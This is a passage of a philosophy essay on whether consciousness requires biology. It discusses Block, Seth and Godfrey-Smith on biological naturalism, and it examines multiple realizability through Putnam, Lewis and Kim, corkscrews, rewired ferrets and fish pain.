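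Block's distinction is more useful for thinking about things very unlike us. Since humans have both the roles and the realizers, we have to decide which to extrapolate from. If we go by roles, an AI system that reasons and talks looks like a stronger candidate for consciousness than an animal with a small, simple nervous system. The animal looks like the better candidate if we go by realizers, because it has the same kind of electrochemical signaling as we do. In an interview about the paper, Block told Sean Carroll that a simple organism might have phenomenal consciousness without much access to information for reasoning and deciding, and that a machine might have the access without the experience.

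The contrast is less sharp than Block makes it, because simple animals also perform computations. Neuroscientists study computation in ants, and a functionalist can count an ant as conscious if it performs the right computations.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau responded more bluntly, and the blog post sums up his response as "Where's the mechanism?" Block's candidate is the changing mixture of ions in the fluid between neurons, but he concedes that other ions could do the same job as sodium and potassium. If so, it is hard to see why ions should be essential, rather than whatever they do. Carroll understands Block to accept that different chemical reactions with the same physiology would be enough for consciousness. Block's view then starts to look like functionalism at a finer level of detail, and the blog post suggests that the real dispute is over which layer of functions matters.

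I think this criticism goes a little too far. Hydrogen and oxygen have effects too, but nobody infers that water is a causal role. If every physical mechanism counted as a role because it has effects, functionalism would exclude nothing. Still, Block has to set the requirement for consciousness somewhere between "anything that computes the same function" and "exactly our ions," and he has no principled way to choose where. He says himself that if biology is crucial, finding out why will take a breakthrough.

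### Seth on living systems

Unlike Block, who looks for the missing ingredient in synapses, the neuroscientist Anil Seth looks for it in life. Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He doesn't limit life to carbon chemistry. He argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. By computation he means applying a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols, as a digital computer does.

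You can move a program to another computer and get the same results because engineers design computers so that the physical details of a chip don't affect the program. Computers use energy to correct errors that would break this separation. Seth argues that brains have no such division between software and hardware. One of his examples, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide. Neurons use it as a signal, but it passes through cell membranes, so it doesn't travel only along the connections that a wiring diagram would show. Another example is that neurons may fire some of their spikes to keep themselves in working order, by preventing a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, and these spikes affect other neurons just as any others do.

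Whether we can ignore such details is partly an empirical question. Seth calls a high-level description of a system informationally closed if knowing the lower-level details wouldn't help predict what happens at the high level. Working computers are designed to have this property. Researchers have developed ways to measure it, so they may be able to find out to what extent brains have it too. If a description of the brain in terms of spikes turned out to be closed, a computational functionalist would have a good reason to leave out the chemistry.

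Even if brains lack this closure, that is a problem for only some functionalists. Piccinini (2018), in *Non-Computational Functionalism*, defends the option that consciousness is functional but not computational, and distinguishes this from the identity theory. Eric Schwitzgebel similarly points out in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that functionalism alone doesn't imply that a digital computer could be conscious. If only neurons could play the role of pain, as on the "tethering" views that Saad describes, pain would require biological material even though pain itself would be the role and not the neurons that play it.

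Seth also points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates the weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might have no experiences. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding two numbers really does add them. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like rain or more like addition. Seth accepts that a simulation would be guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness.

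### From metabolism to experience

Seth's positive argument begins with the self-production of living cells, which biologists call autopoiesis. A cell uses the materials and energy it takes in to rebuild its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself, and computers don't make themselves either.

Seth uses the theory of predictive processing to connect self-production with experience. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and revises its predictions to reduce the difference between them and the signals that arrive. What you see is the brain's best guess about what is in front of you. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those about blood pressure, but it does this mainly to keep the body within livable limits rather than to find out what is there. Seth thinks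 this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences present objects in space.

The link between prediction and life comes from Karl Friston's free energy principle. In its usual form, the free energy *F* of an organism is:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *s* is the sensory signal, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of that signal according to the organism's model of the world. The term −ln *p*(*s*) is larger when the signal is less probable, so it measures surprise. *D* measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of the signal is from the best guess it could make with that model. *D* is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise. An organism can't measure its surprise directly, but it can reduce *F* by improving its guess or by acting to change the signal.

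Under certain assumptions, the average surprise over a long time equals the entropy of the signals, a measure of how widely they vary. To stay alive, an organism has to remain within a narrow range of conditions out of all those possible. Seth infers that cells and brains do versions of the same thing when they maintain themselves and when they perceive. He suggests that the free energy involved in metabolism and the free energy involved in perception are in some physical sense the same, though he notes that scientists still dispute what this means.

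A person under general anesthesia is alive, and her neurons are still maintaining themselves, but she has no experiences. Being alive is therefore not enough for having experiences. Seth can accept this, because he claims only that life is necessary. But he leaves open what distinguishes conscious living systems from unconscious ones, and a non-living system might be able to have that feature too.

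Several of the properties Seth does mention are not unique to living things either. In one of his own examples, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting chips worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Nobody could have separated what these chips did from their physical make-up, even though they were not alive. Continuous signals, electromagnetic fields and precise timing also occur in ordinary electronics.

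Self-production is a better candidate for something only living things do. But we also need a reason to think it matters to experience, and Seth's reason depends on prediction.

### Godfrey-Smith without prediction

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who works on animal minds, agrees with Seth that consciousness is biological but thinks Seth relies too much on prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), he accepts that many animals may perceive by correcting their guesses, but rejects the more ambitious idea that animals also act to make their sensory signals less surprising.

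Godfrey-Smith's main example is the male funnel-web spider, which spends nearly all its life in a den, ambushing prey. To mate, it has to go outside, where it will meet many surprises. Staying in for another day would always be more predictable, but no female will come to the den, so a male that never left would have no offspring. Seth has replied to similar objections that organisms must let some things change in order to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproducing isn't a way of keeping anything the same, since a male that stays in its den remains in perfectly good condition without reproducing.

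Coral spawning is another example. Many corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and fertilization depends on their neighbors doing so at the same time. A coral never finds out whether it timed this well, so good timing doesn't make its later signals any more predictable. Genes for good timing do spread, so the population could be said to register the result. But Godfrey-Smith thinks "prediction" is then only a metaphor, and it no longer tells us anything about how an individual will behave.

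These examples don't refute the mathematics of free energy, and a defender could build "I will mate" into the spider's model as an expectation. But if we can add an expectation for whatever an animal does, the principle no longer explains why the animal does it. Without prediction, Seth can still appeal to metabolism and self-production, but he loses his explanation of how they shape what experiences are like.

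Godfrey-Smith's own view gives a larger role to nervous systems. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he connects consciousness with electrical oscillations across cell membranes in living brains, and he doubts that artificial hardware could reproduce them. This is more specific than an appeal to life in general. But large, slow oscillations also occur in the cortex during dreamless sleep, so he needs to say which oscillations matter and why. He also isn't arguing for the identity theory. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he says that one can reject the familiar claims about multiple realizability and remain a functionalist.

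### Schwitzgebel's dilemma

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel asks biological naturalists what difference the biology makes. They could say that it gives animals some ability that computers can't have, such as a kind of behavior or a large-scale feature of their thinking, or that a computer might have all the same abilities and still not be conscious. He reads Godfrey-Smith as taking the first view and Searle as taking the second, and thinks that Block explores both.

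If biology provides a special ability, biological naturalists still have to show that consciousness requires it and that computers can't realistically have it. Most of the abilities in the leading scientific theories, such as broadcasting information or monitoring one's own mental states, look like things a computer could do. Digital computers are also fast enough to approximate continuous and parallel processes well. Schwitzgebel considers an animal that is conscious but not very sophisticated, perhaps a frog. Computers can't yet move around a complicated environment as well as a frog does, but they are improving, and we would need an argument that they will never match frogs at this.

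If a biological naturalist did find such an argument, it would support the biological requirement but wouldn't help an identity theorist much. Biology would matter because of the ability it provides, and a functionalist can say that consciousness consists in having that ability.

Suppose a computer could do everything the frog does, with the same broad organization inside, and still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel objects, based on the case of aliens with other chemistries, that it would be arbitrary to make our own material the standard. He also objects that consciousness would no longer be an important psychological property, because two creatures could learn, plan and cooperate equally well even if only one of them had experiences. He doesn't rule this out, but he thinks anyone who believes it needs to argue for it.

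Identity theorists can partly answer the objection that, on their view, experiences do nothing. They have to accept that other states could have the same effects as experiences, but experiences can still have those effects. A gasoline car and an electric car can go equally fast, but combustion still moves the gasoline car. In the same way, pain can be a neural state that makes a frog jump away from a hot surface, even if some other state would make a computerized frog jump just as far.

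This doesn't explain why we should think the computerized frog's state isn't an experience too. We can open the hoods and see that only one car has combustion because we already know what combustion is. We can also check the frogs for neurons, but finding none shows that there is no pain only if we already know that pain is a neural state.

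## The multiple realizability argument and what it would prove

If pain is a neural state, then every creature that feels pain must have that neural state. In *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967, Putnam doubted that reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain would all share one.

### Putnam and Fodor

According to Putnam, a brain-state theorist has to find one physical-chemical state that all creatures in pain share. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of being in it, and Putnam was certain that octopuses feel pain. No physically possible creature that can't feel pain can be capable of being in that state. The laws of nature must also guarantee that any extraterrestrials that feel pain have it too.

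Putnam allowed that such a state might exist. Octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells, so he thought evolution might also produce the same physical basis for pain everywhere. But he called this "an ambitious hypothesis", and brain-state theorists need a similar one for every psychological state. If, for example, a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry but hunger has a different physical correlate in each, the theory is false. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that we could find a case like this.

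Hunger is a less useful example against the theories discussed here, which are only about phenomenal properties. We call an animal hungry mostly because it looks for food and stops when it has eaten enough. Two animals may both behave this way even if their hunger feels different, or if one of them feels nothing. A critic of the biological identity theory needs an example of two creatures that have the same *feeling* but different biological states.

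Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. He modeled an organism as a probabilistic automaton. For each internal state and each set of sensory inputs, a table gives the probability of every possible next state and output. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so even a body combined with a soul could fit it. To feel pain, an organism needs the right kind of table, with something like preferences and an ability to learn, and must receive certain inputs, normally from organs that detect damage. Putnam argued that when two animals behave alike, we have some reason to think they are organized alike and a much weaker reason to think they are physically alike. He was comparing two empirical hypotheses rather than relying on what we can imagine.

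In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) used multiple realizability to argue that sciences such as psychology don't reduce to physics. Suppose psychologists discover a law that creatures in mental state A go on to be in mental state B. To reduce this law to a physical one, we would need three things:

- a physical state X that creatures have when and only when they have A
- a physical state Y that creatures have when and only when they have B
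- a physical law that X leads to Y

If a mental state has different physical realizers in different creatures, we can describe it in physical terms only with a list such as "X1 or X2 or X3". Fodor thought that such a list wouldn't appear in any law of physics. Economics, for example, has laws about money, which can be shells, banknotes or a signature on a check, but physics has no law about things that are shells or banknotes or signatures.

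Fodor was still a physicalist, who held that each particular pain is a particular physical event. This view is known as token physicalism. (The word "pepper" has six letters if we count tokens but only three if we count types.) Token physicalism is too weak for identity theorists, who think all pains of one kind share a biological property. But they can accept much of what Fodor says about laws, because N might be a real property of brains even if neuroscientists never need a law that mentions it.

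### The argument step by step

A simpler argument against the identity theory doesn't involve laws or reduction. Let P be the property of having exactly the pain you feel when you burn your hand, and let N be any biological property.

1. If P is N, then necessarily, whatever has P has N, and whatever has N has P.
2. Possibly, something has P without having N.
3. So P is not N.

In symbols, with □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly":

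1. P = N → □∀x(Px ↔ Nx)
2. ◇∃x(Px ∧ ¬Nx)
3. P ≠ N

Premise 1 again follows from the necessity of identity, since "P" and "N" are both rigid designators. Premise 2 requires only one possible case, and the creature need never actually exist.

You don't have to be a functionalist to use this argument, because it can be stated without mentioning realizers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* points out that Putnam didn't mention them either in his original argument against identifying mental states with brain states. Kim (1992) observes in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that talk of realization already suggests that a pain is nothing more than a physical state in the right causal setting. A dualist thinks that pain has a nature of its own, which is how it feels, but she can still point out that pain might accompany one neural state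 in you and a different one in an octopus.

### How strong the premise has to be

The argument shows only that a phenomenal property is not the particular neural property first proposed. Suppose an octopus could feel exactly your pain. An octopus has no cerebral cortex, so your pain would not be a state of the cortex. But the octopus does have neurons that fire and release chemicals at synapses, and its nervous system may share some more general property with yours. The identity theorist can propose that property instead of the cortical one. Her critic then has to find a creature that feels the pain but lacks the general property too.

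To prove that pain is not biological at all, the critic must defend premise 2 for every biological property, however general:

For every biological property N, it is possible for something to have P without N.

If a creature with no neurons felt the same kind of pain as you, that would rule out every neural property as what the pain is. If the creature were alive, however, the pain could still be some property that its cells share with yours, so the case would not count against a theorist who thinks that life matters more than neurons. A silicon system that felt the same kind of pain would rule out every biological property. The critic could also rule out every candidate property by using several creatures that feel this kind of pain, as long as each property is missing from at least one of them.

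The identity theorist can't make N too general, because N must also be absent whenever P is. N must include the octopus but exclude an anesthetized patient, whose neurons are still alive, and a person whose pain feels different from yours. Nobody has found such a property for any pain, or shown that none exists.

A neural property can cover a large part of the brain and still be general, because it can leave out details. In *Fodor on multiple realizability and nonreductive physicalism*, Bermúdez and Cahen (2020) agree that, within a single species, we can't identify a mental state with one exact pattern of firing, neuron by neuron, since different patterns can go with the same state. They suggest looking instead at properties such as the average firing rate of a population of neurons. Two patterns can differ in every cell and have the same average, just as two rooms can have the same temperature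 although their molecules move differently. A bare average is probably too general, because the same rate might go with pain in one group of neurons and with a smell in another. But the example shows that neural states can differ in detail without differing in N.

We also have to keep P fixed. If the octopus feels a different kind of pain from yours, it doesn't have P, and your pain could still be a state of your cortex. You and the octopus would then share only the broader property of being in some kind of pain. That is a phenomenal property too, so the identity theorist would need a broader biological property to identify it with.

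### Which thesis each case would refute

The three biological theses are not equally exposed. Suppose that each of the following creatures feels exactly your pain:

| Creature | Biological identity theory | Biological supervenience | Biological requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An octopus | True only if you and it share a suitable biological property | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A living alien without neurons | True only if you and it share a suitable biological property, which can't be neural | Unaffected if the alien's pain has a biological base | Unaffected |
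| A silicon system that our laws of nature permit | False | False | False |
| A silicon system that only other laws would permit | False | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The octopus and alien examples are compatible with biological supervenience, which allows an experience to have different bases in different creatures as long as each base is biological.

Many people can easily imagine a silicon system in pain. An identity theorist can deny that such a case is possible, as she does with Smart's aching stone, so her critic needs some reason to think that it is. Even if it is possible, that may not refute the biological requirement, because a counterexample has to be possible under our laws of nature, and we don't discover those laws by imagining things. Octopuses avoid this problem because they exist and so are possible under our laws, but we have to find out whether any octopus feels what we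 feel.

Some functionalists think they can show that pain is multiply realizable by reflecting on the concept of pain. According to Kim, many philosophers after Putnam came to treat multiple realizability as a conceptual truth, because defining pain by its role doesn't restrict what plays that role. But an identity theorist rejects this definition, at least as an account of how pain feels, so she won't be persuaded by a possibility that depends on it.

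### Lewis's madman and Martian

Other philosophers accept that very different creatures can be in pain, and adjust the identity claim to allow for it. David Lewis described two cases in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). The madman is human, and when he is in pain he has the same neural state as other humans in pain, and it hurts. But his pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. The Martian avoids injury and hates pain as much as we do, but he has no neurons. When you pinch his skin, fluid inflates small cavities in his feet, and that state plays the same causal role in him as a neural state does in us.

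A simple functionalist has to say that the madman is not in pain, and a simple identity theorist has to say the same of the Martian. Lewis wanted both to be in pain, so he defined pain relative to a population. Pain in humans is whichever state typically plays the pain role in humans, and pain in Martians is whichever state typically plays it in Martians. The madman is in pain because he has the state that plays the role in other people. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, therefore keeps identities between types of state, but restricts each to a kind of creature:

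pain-in-humans = N

pain-in-Martians = F (the inflation of the cavities)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Lewis compared the situation to a lottery as early as 1969. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem to contradict each other until someone adds "this week" to one and "last week" to the other.

If "pain" works like "the winning number", it isn't rigid. "Pain is N" can then be true without being necessarily true, and the argument against identity fails at premise 1. Lewis knew that Kripke disagreed, and he defended his view by comparing two situations. The first is a time when you were actually in severe pain. In the second, which is imagined, some other state plays the pain role in you, you are in that state, and everything else is as similar as possible. Lewis thought you couldn't tell the two situations apart without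 a laborious investigation. But if "pain" always refers to the state you were actually in, you wouldn't be in pain in the imagined situation, and surely you would notice that you weren't.

An identity theorist can answer that the two states affect your judgments in the same way, so you would judge yourself to be in pain either way, but it doesn't follow that you would feel the same. This answer has the unwelcome consequence that someone could be completely convinced that she was in agony and be wrong. The critic doesn't have to settle the matter, because even if Lewis is right about the English word "pain", we can introduce a rigid name for the feeling itself, as Pautz does with R, and ask which property that feeling is.

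Suppose the Martian's pain feels exactly like yours. Lewis can't set the feeling aside as a separate topic, because he insists in the paper (reprinted with a postscript in Lewis 1983) that pain is a feeling, and that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing. So what do your neural state and the Martian's inflated cavities have in common?

Lewis answers that you and the Martian share the property of *being in pain*, which is the property of being in whatever state plays the pain role for your kind. But this isn't a biological property, because a silicon creature could have it too. It is much the same property that functionalists originally wanted to identify with pain. Lewis also denies that it causes anything. If some meat cooked because you fried it in Footscray, he argues, it would be absurd to count its being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora as a further cause.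 So if the feeling is what you and the Martian share, it makes neither of you wince. This should worry anyone who became a physicalist because of the causal argument, which starts from the claim that pain moves your hand. If the feeling is the neural state instead, the Martian doesn't have it, and we were wrong to suppose that you both feel the same.

Lewis's theory also makes your feelings depend on other creatures. Someone could be in exactly the brain state you are in when you feel pain, but belong to a population in which that state plays the role of thirst. She would be thirsty and not in pain, even though she was internally identical to you. An identity theorist who holds that exact copies of a brain have the same experiences can't accept this.

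### Kim's local reductions

Kim replaces Lewis's populations with structure types, which are groups of systems built alike in the relevant respects. He begins with the claim that each mental state has one physical correlate in all creatures. Once we accept multiple realizability, he says, we should restrict this to one correlate for each structure type K:

As a matter of law, anything of type K is in pain if and only if it has the physical state N-for-K.

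Within a type, the physical state has to be necessary for pain as well as sufficient. Kim supports this by considering someone who designs a system with a psychology. The designer has to control both when the system is in pain and when it isn't, and a state that only guarantees pain wouldn't let her ensure its absence. Scientists could use laws linking physical states to pain within a type to explain pain in humans, and other laws of this kind to explain pain in octopuses. Kim thinks these local reductions are all we need and that scientists produce them all the time.

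Temperature is a popular example of a property that physicists can explain even though it is realized differently in different things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, but we need a different account for solids, whose molecules vibrate in a lattice, and another for plasmas. Even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature.

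But physicists can also tell us what a gas and a solid at the same temperature have in common. If *S* is the entropy of a thing, *E* its energy and *T* its temperature, then at constant volume:

1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*

Temperature is defined by how much a little extra energy raises a thing's entropy, with a larger increase meaning a lower temperature. No net heat flows between two things at the same temperature when they touch. Temperature in this sense is abstract enough for gases, solids and radiation all to have it. To explain in the same way how you and the Martian can have the same pain, we would need a property you both have, and the obvious candidates are functional.

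Local reductions don't give us that property. If pain in humans is N and pain in Martians is F, we know what happens in each when it hurts, but we don't know why N and F feel alike. The same problem can arise within a single animal. Kim allows that the neural basis of pain might change during an animal's life, in which case he would put the animal under different structure types at different times. Your headache today and an identical one you had at age ten might then belong to different local reductions, and we would still want to know why they felt the same. Bermúdez and Cahen's suggestion is more helpful here, because some average over many neurons could have stayed the same while the individual neurons changed what they do.

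### Disjunctive properties and jade

You are in N and the Martian is in F, so you share the property of being in N or F. If we add every other state that could be pain to this disjunction, perhaps infinitely many, we get a property that all possible creatures in pain share. Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc. Kim complains that Putnam gave no reason, and finds one in Fodor's assumption that a disjunction of very different kinds is not itself a kind.

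Kim compares pain to jade, which is really two minerals with different chemical structures, jadeite and nephrite. If you examined a thousand pieces of green jade and then learned that they were all jadeite, you would have no good reason to expect nephrite to be green. Jade is therefore a poor category to generalize about, and mineralogists do better to study the two minerals separately. Kim thinks that if pain has realizers as different as these, studying human pain will teach us little about Martian pain. Fodor had hoped that multiple realizability would keep psychology independent of physics, but Kim thinks it splits psychology into a separate science for each structure type. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, disputes Kim's conclusion that multiply realized psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

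Whoever is right about science, jade is a bad model for two pains that feel alike. Jadeite and nephrite can look the same because they reflect light in similar ways, even though their compositions differ. But how the pains feel is what we want to explain, so we can't dismiss their likeness as mere appearance.

The disjunctive property doesn't explain it either. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis mentions the property of being a club or a tub. A golf club and a bathtub share this property, but that doesn't make them more alike. Similarly, you and the Martian would share "N or F" even if his state felt nothing like yours. The choice of disjuncts also needs explaining. We included F and left out the neural state that goes with smelling coffee, presumably because F hurts or because F plays the pain role. Either way, we relied on something the pains already had in common.

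The move also doesn't help a biological theorist if one item on the list is a silicon state. A creature with no biology could then have the disjunctive property, so the property wouldn't be biological.

Someone who accepts only biological supervenience can say that you and a living alien share P itself, a single property with a different base in each of you. She then has to explain why such different bases give rise to the same feeling. If she says that they play the same role, she is explaining the feeling by a functional property, and it becomes hard to see why the bases must be biological. A dualist could posit a separate law for each base, but Smart already objected to even one set of such laws. An identity theorist avoids these difficulties if she can find a biological property shared by all creatures in the same pain, or if she can deny that the creatures in question are in the same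 pain. She can try either response for the octopus, but only the denial for the silicon system.

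## Do animals with different brains have the same experiences?

Putnam's octopuses certainly have unusual nervous systems. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and its last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. But this doesn't show that an octopus ever feels what we feel, as it would have to do to be a counterexample to the identity theory. Figdor notes that philosophers still rely largely on intuition and analogy when they argue for multiple realization in existing creatures. (Like many others, she uses "multiple realization" for actual cases and "multiple realizability" for possible ones.)

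### Coarse descriptions of minds and fine descriptions of brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that Putnam described hunger very coarsely when he counted a mammal and an octopus as both hungry. The two animals look for different foods in different ways, so their hunger also differs when described in more detail. Bechtel and Mundale think multiple realizability seemed obvious because philosophers described mental states coarsely and brain states finely. They expect mental states and brain states to match one to one if we describe both at the same level of detail. They expanded the argument in *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999).

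The objection works only if brains have coarse features in common, and Bechtel and Mundale find evidence of this in how neuroscientists map brains. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map of the human cortex is still a common reference, compared 55 mammal species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys and assumed the general organization would be similar in humans. In brain-imaging studies, researchers fit different people's brains to a common template and average the activity. Bechtel and Mundale point out that the averages would show little if people's brains did the same tasks in very different places.

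All of this evidence comes from mammals, however. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues against relying on brain structures that animals inherited from a common ancestor. Monkeys and humans have similar visual areas because they are related, so the similarity doesn't show whether a visual system could be built another way. Testing that requires traits that evolved separately, such as the complex brains of octopuses and vertebrates. Nobody can number the areas of an octopus brain by matching them to Brodmann's.

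Bechtel and Mundale stress that neuroscientists also identify brain areas partly by what they do. If we call a region "visual" in two species because it processes visual signals in both, it isn't surprising that the region has the same function in both. A functionalist can welcome this, and Bechtel and Mundale don't think that rejecting multiple realizability requires rejecting functionalism.

The objection still weakens the octopus example, because we know about the octopus's pain only in coarse terms, such as that it withdraws from injuries and learns to avoid them. The identity theorist can say that your pain and the octopus's would turn out to differ if we could describe them as finely as we describe the brains. But if every neural difference changed the experience, no two people would ever have had the same pain, so she has to say which differences matter.

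### Corkscrews

A red corkscrew and a blue one differ physically but remove a cork in the same way, because their color plays no part in removing it. In "Multiple Realizations" (2000), Lawrence Shapiro argued that the same is true of a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design. Both metals are rigid, and only the rigidity matters. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew do remove a cork in different ways. The first has a single lever that you brace against the rim of the bottle, while the second has two toothed arms that lift the screw when you push them down.

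Shapiro used examples like these to pose a dilemma for anyone who says that two creatures realize the same mental state differently:

- If the creatures share the properties that matter to the state, their other differences are like the color of a corkscrew, and they don't realize the state differently.
- If they differ in the properties that matter, they may have so little in common that we have no good reason to say they share one mental state.

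Almost everything that two different designs of corkscrew have in common follows from their removing corks, but both are corkscrews because removing corks is all it takes to be one. The same reasoning applies to pain only if playing the role of pain is all it takes to be pain. If an octopus has a state that plays this role through a quite different mechanism, a functionalist will say that the state is pain, and a biological theorist can say that it is something else that does the same job.

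Natural selection favors anything with useful effects, whatever its structure, so we have good reason to expect evolution to have produced different mechanisms for avoiding injury. But we have no similar reason to expect animals with different mechanisms to feel the same, because selection can favor a feeling only for what it does.

Polger and Shapiro turned these ideas into a test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). On their account, two things realize one kind differently only if they meet four criteria:

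1. One science, such as psychology, counts them as the same kind of thing.
2. Another science, such as neuroscience, counts them as different kinds.
3. The features that make them different for the second science are among those that make them the same for the first.
4. The differences between them don't just match variation that the first science already recognizes within the kind.

The two corkscrew designs meet all four conditions. The red and blue corkscrews fail the third, because color doesn't help make either of them a corkscrew. Two waiter's corkscrews that differ only in the length of the lever fail the fourth. The lever matters, but the corkscrew with the longer lever is easier to use, so the two do slightly different things rather than the same thing in different ways. Similarly, two people who have slightly different light receptors and match colors slightly differently are not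 an example of the same color vision with two different bases.

### Ferrets with visual signals in the auditory cortex

A visual system that ran on auditory cortex would be a good candidate for multiple realization. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues produced something close to this in ferrets, which are born while the connections to their cortex are still forming. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, they damaged one of the usual targets of the nerve fibers from the eyes and cut the fibers that carry signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus. The fibers from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to the primary auditory cortex (A1).

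In the primary visual cortex, V1, each cell responds best to edges at a certain angle. Cells that prefer the same angle lie together, and in places the preferred angles turn around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared the rewired primary auditory cortex, A1, of four ferrets with V1 in three normal ones. Cells in the rewired A1 were as selective for angle as those in V1 and also formed pinwheels. But the rewired A1 had only 1.1 pinwheel centers per square millimeter, compared with 4.5 in V1, and its groups of cells with the same preference were larger and less regular. Its long-range internal connections were patchier than those in normal auditory cortex but less patchy than those in V1.

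To find out whether the ferrets would treat these signals as lights or as sounds, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets learned to go left when a light appeared to the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then the researchers showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced this light as most like a sound would have gone right, but the ferrets went left.

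The animals might have been using some remaining part of the normal visual pathway. To rule this out, the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side, and performance hardly changed (Makin and Krakauer, 2023, *Against cortical reorganisation*). When they destroyed the rewired A1 as well, the ferrets became much worse at detecting the light, though not at detecting sounds. In a further test, ferrets could tell wide stripes from narrow ones using the rewired pathway, but they couldn't see stripes as fine as with the normal pathway.

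The ferrets meet Polger and Shapiro's first two criteria, at least on a coarse description. Both sides of the brain let the animal see a light, and neuroscientists count V1 and A1 as different areas. The third criterion is less clearly met. The rewired A1 has visual input and cells that respond to edges, which seem to be what matters for vision in V1. It differs from V1 in its location and in what it would have done without the surgery, but these differences may matter no more to seeing than a corkscrew's color matters to removing a cork.

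Makin and Krakauer support this reading. They think that A1 and V1 have similar basic circuits to begin with, and that the rewired A1 detected the light using a general ability to pick up signals from any sense. The experimenters had suggested something similar. Makin and Krakauer add that it is an open question whether the surgery would have worked if it had sent the visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which doesn't have these circuits.

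Some of the remaining differences, such as the smaller number of pinwheels, probably do affect how the cortex processes an image. But the animals also see less sharply with the rewired side, so these differences may fail the fourth criterion. The experiments don't settle this, because they don't show that the less orderly map causes the poorer vision. Vision may be poorer because the fibers that grew along the new route carry less detail.

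The ferrets therefore aren't a clear case of the same vision with a different neural basis, but they are a problem for an identity theorist who defines N by its location. If the rewired side gives a ferret visual experiences, those experiences can't be activity in V1. The identity theorist would have to define N by how the cells respond and what they connect to, and a functionalist will say that these are parts of a causal role. The identity theorist can answer that N is still a way of organizing neurons, and that the ferrets are no evidence that anything other than neurons would be enough.

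Mind Hacks concludes that an animal experiences visual stimuli as visual wherever in the brain it first processes them. This goes beyond the results, because the ferrets had only two options. Even if the new light looked very strange, they would still have gone left as long as it seemed more like a light than a sound. They may also have responded to the light without experiencing it. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can move their eyes toward targets they don't consciously see.

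### Why computers make the premise seem obvious

Most philosophers of mind still consider multiple realizability obvious. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, published seven years after their book, Polger and Shapiro suspect that much of its appeal comes from comparing thinking to computing. The same program can run on very different hardware, so if thinking is a kind of computing, it seems that thinking could run on different hardware too.

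Polger and Shapiro point out that something can be like a computer without being one. A stomach isn't a computer, for example, even though we can describe digestion as a function that takes undigested food as input and gives digested food as output. And even if brains do compute, it doesn't follow that other things could do the same computing. People tend to assume that it follows because they think of computation as abstract, but "abstract" has two meanings. A Turing machine is an abstract object with an endless memory, so no physical thing can be identical with it. When neuroscientists describe a brain abstractly, they are only leaving out details. Describing water as "the stuff that fills the oceans" also leaves out details, but water is still necessarily H2O.

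Piccinini argues that computation is "medium-independent", meaning that its rules depend only on differences along certain dimensions, such as a neuron's firing rate, and not on what the system is made of. Polger and Shapiro reply that every causal process is sensitive to some properties and not others. The speed of a ball rolling down a slope doesn't depend on its color, but that doesn't make rolling a computation. Two systems that compute in Piccinini's sense would also have to vary in the same way in space and time, so they would have something physical in common.

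That reply is more useful to physicalists in general than to biological theorists. If neurons and transistors can both vary in the right way, what they have in common is physical but not biological. Polger and Shapiro have a good case that we can't infer multiple realizability from the claim that minds compute, but they haven't shown that minds are not multiply realizable. The inference is weaker still for experiences, because someone might accept that remembering and deciding are computations and still deny that the smell of coffee is one.

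### Fish and headless frogs

Scientists who study animal pain have to decide in practice which differences between brains matter. Some of them argue that fish don't feel pain because feeling pain requires a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, and fish don't have one. Michel discusses this argument in *Fish and Microchips*. Yet fish behave as if injuries hurt. When researchers inject fish with an irritating chemical, the fish will leave an interesting tank for a bare one if the bare one contains a painkiller. Fish can also avoid a place for months after being caught there on a hook.

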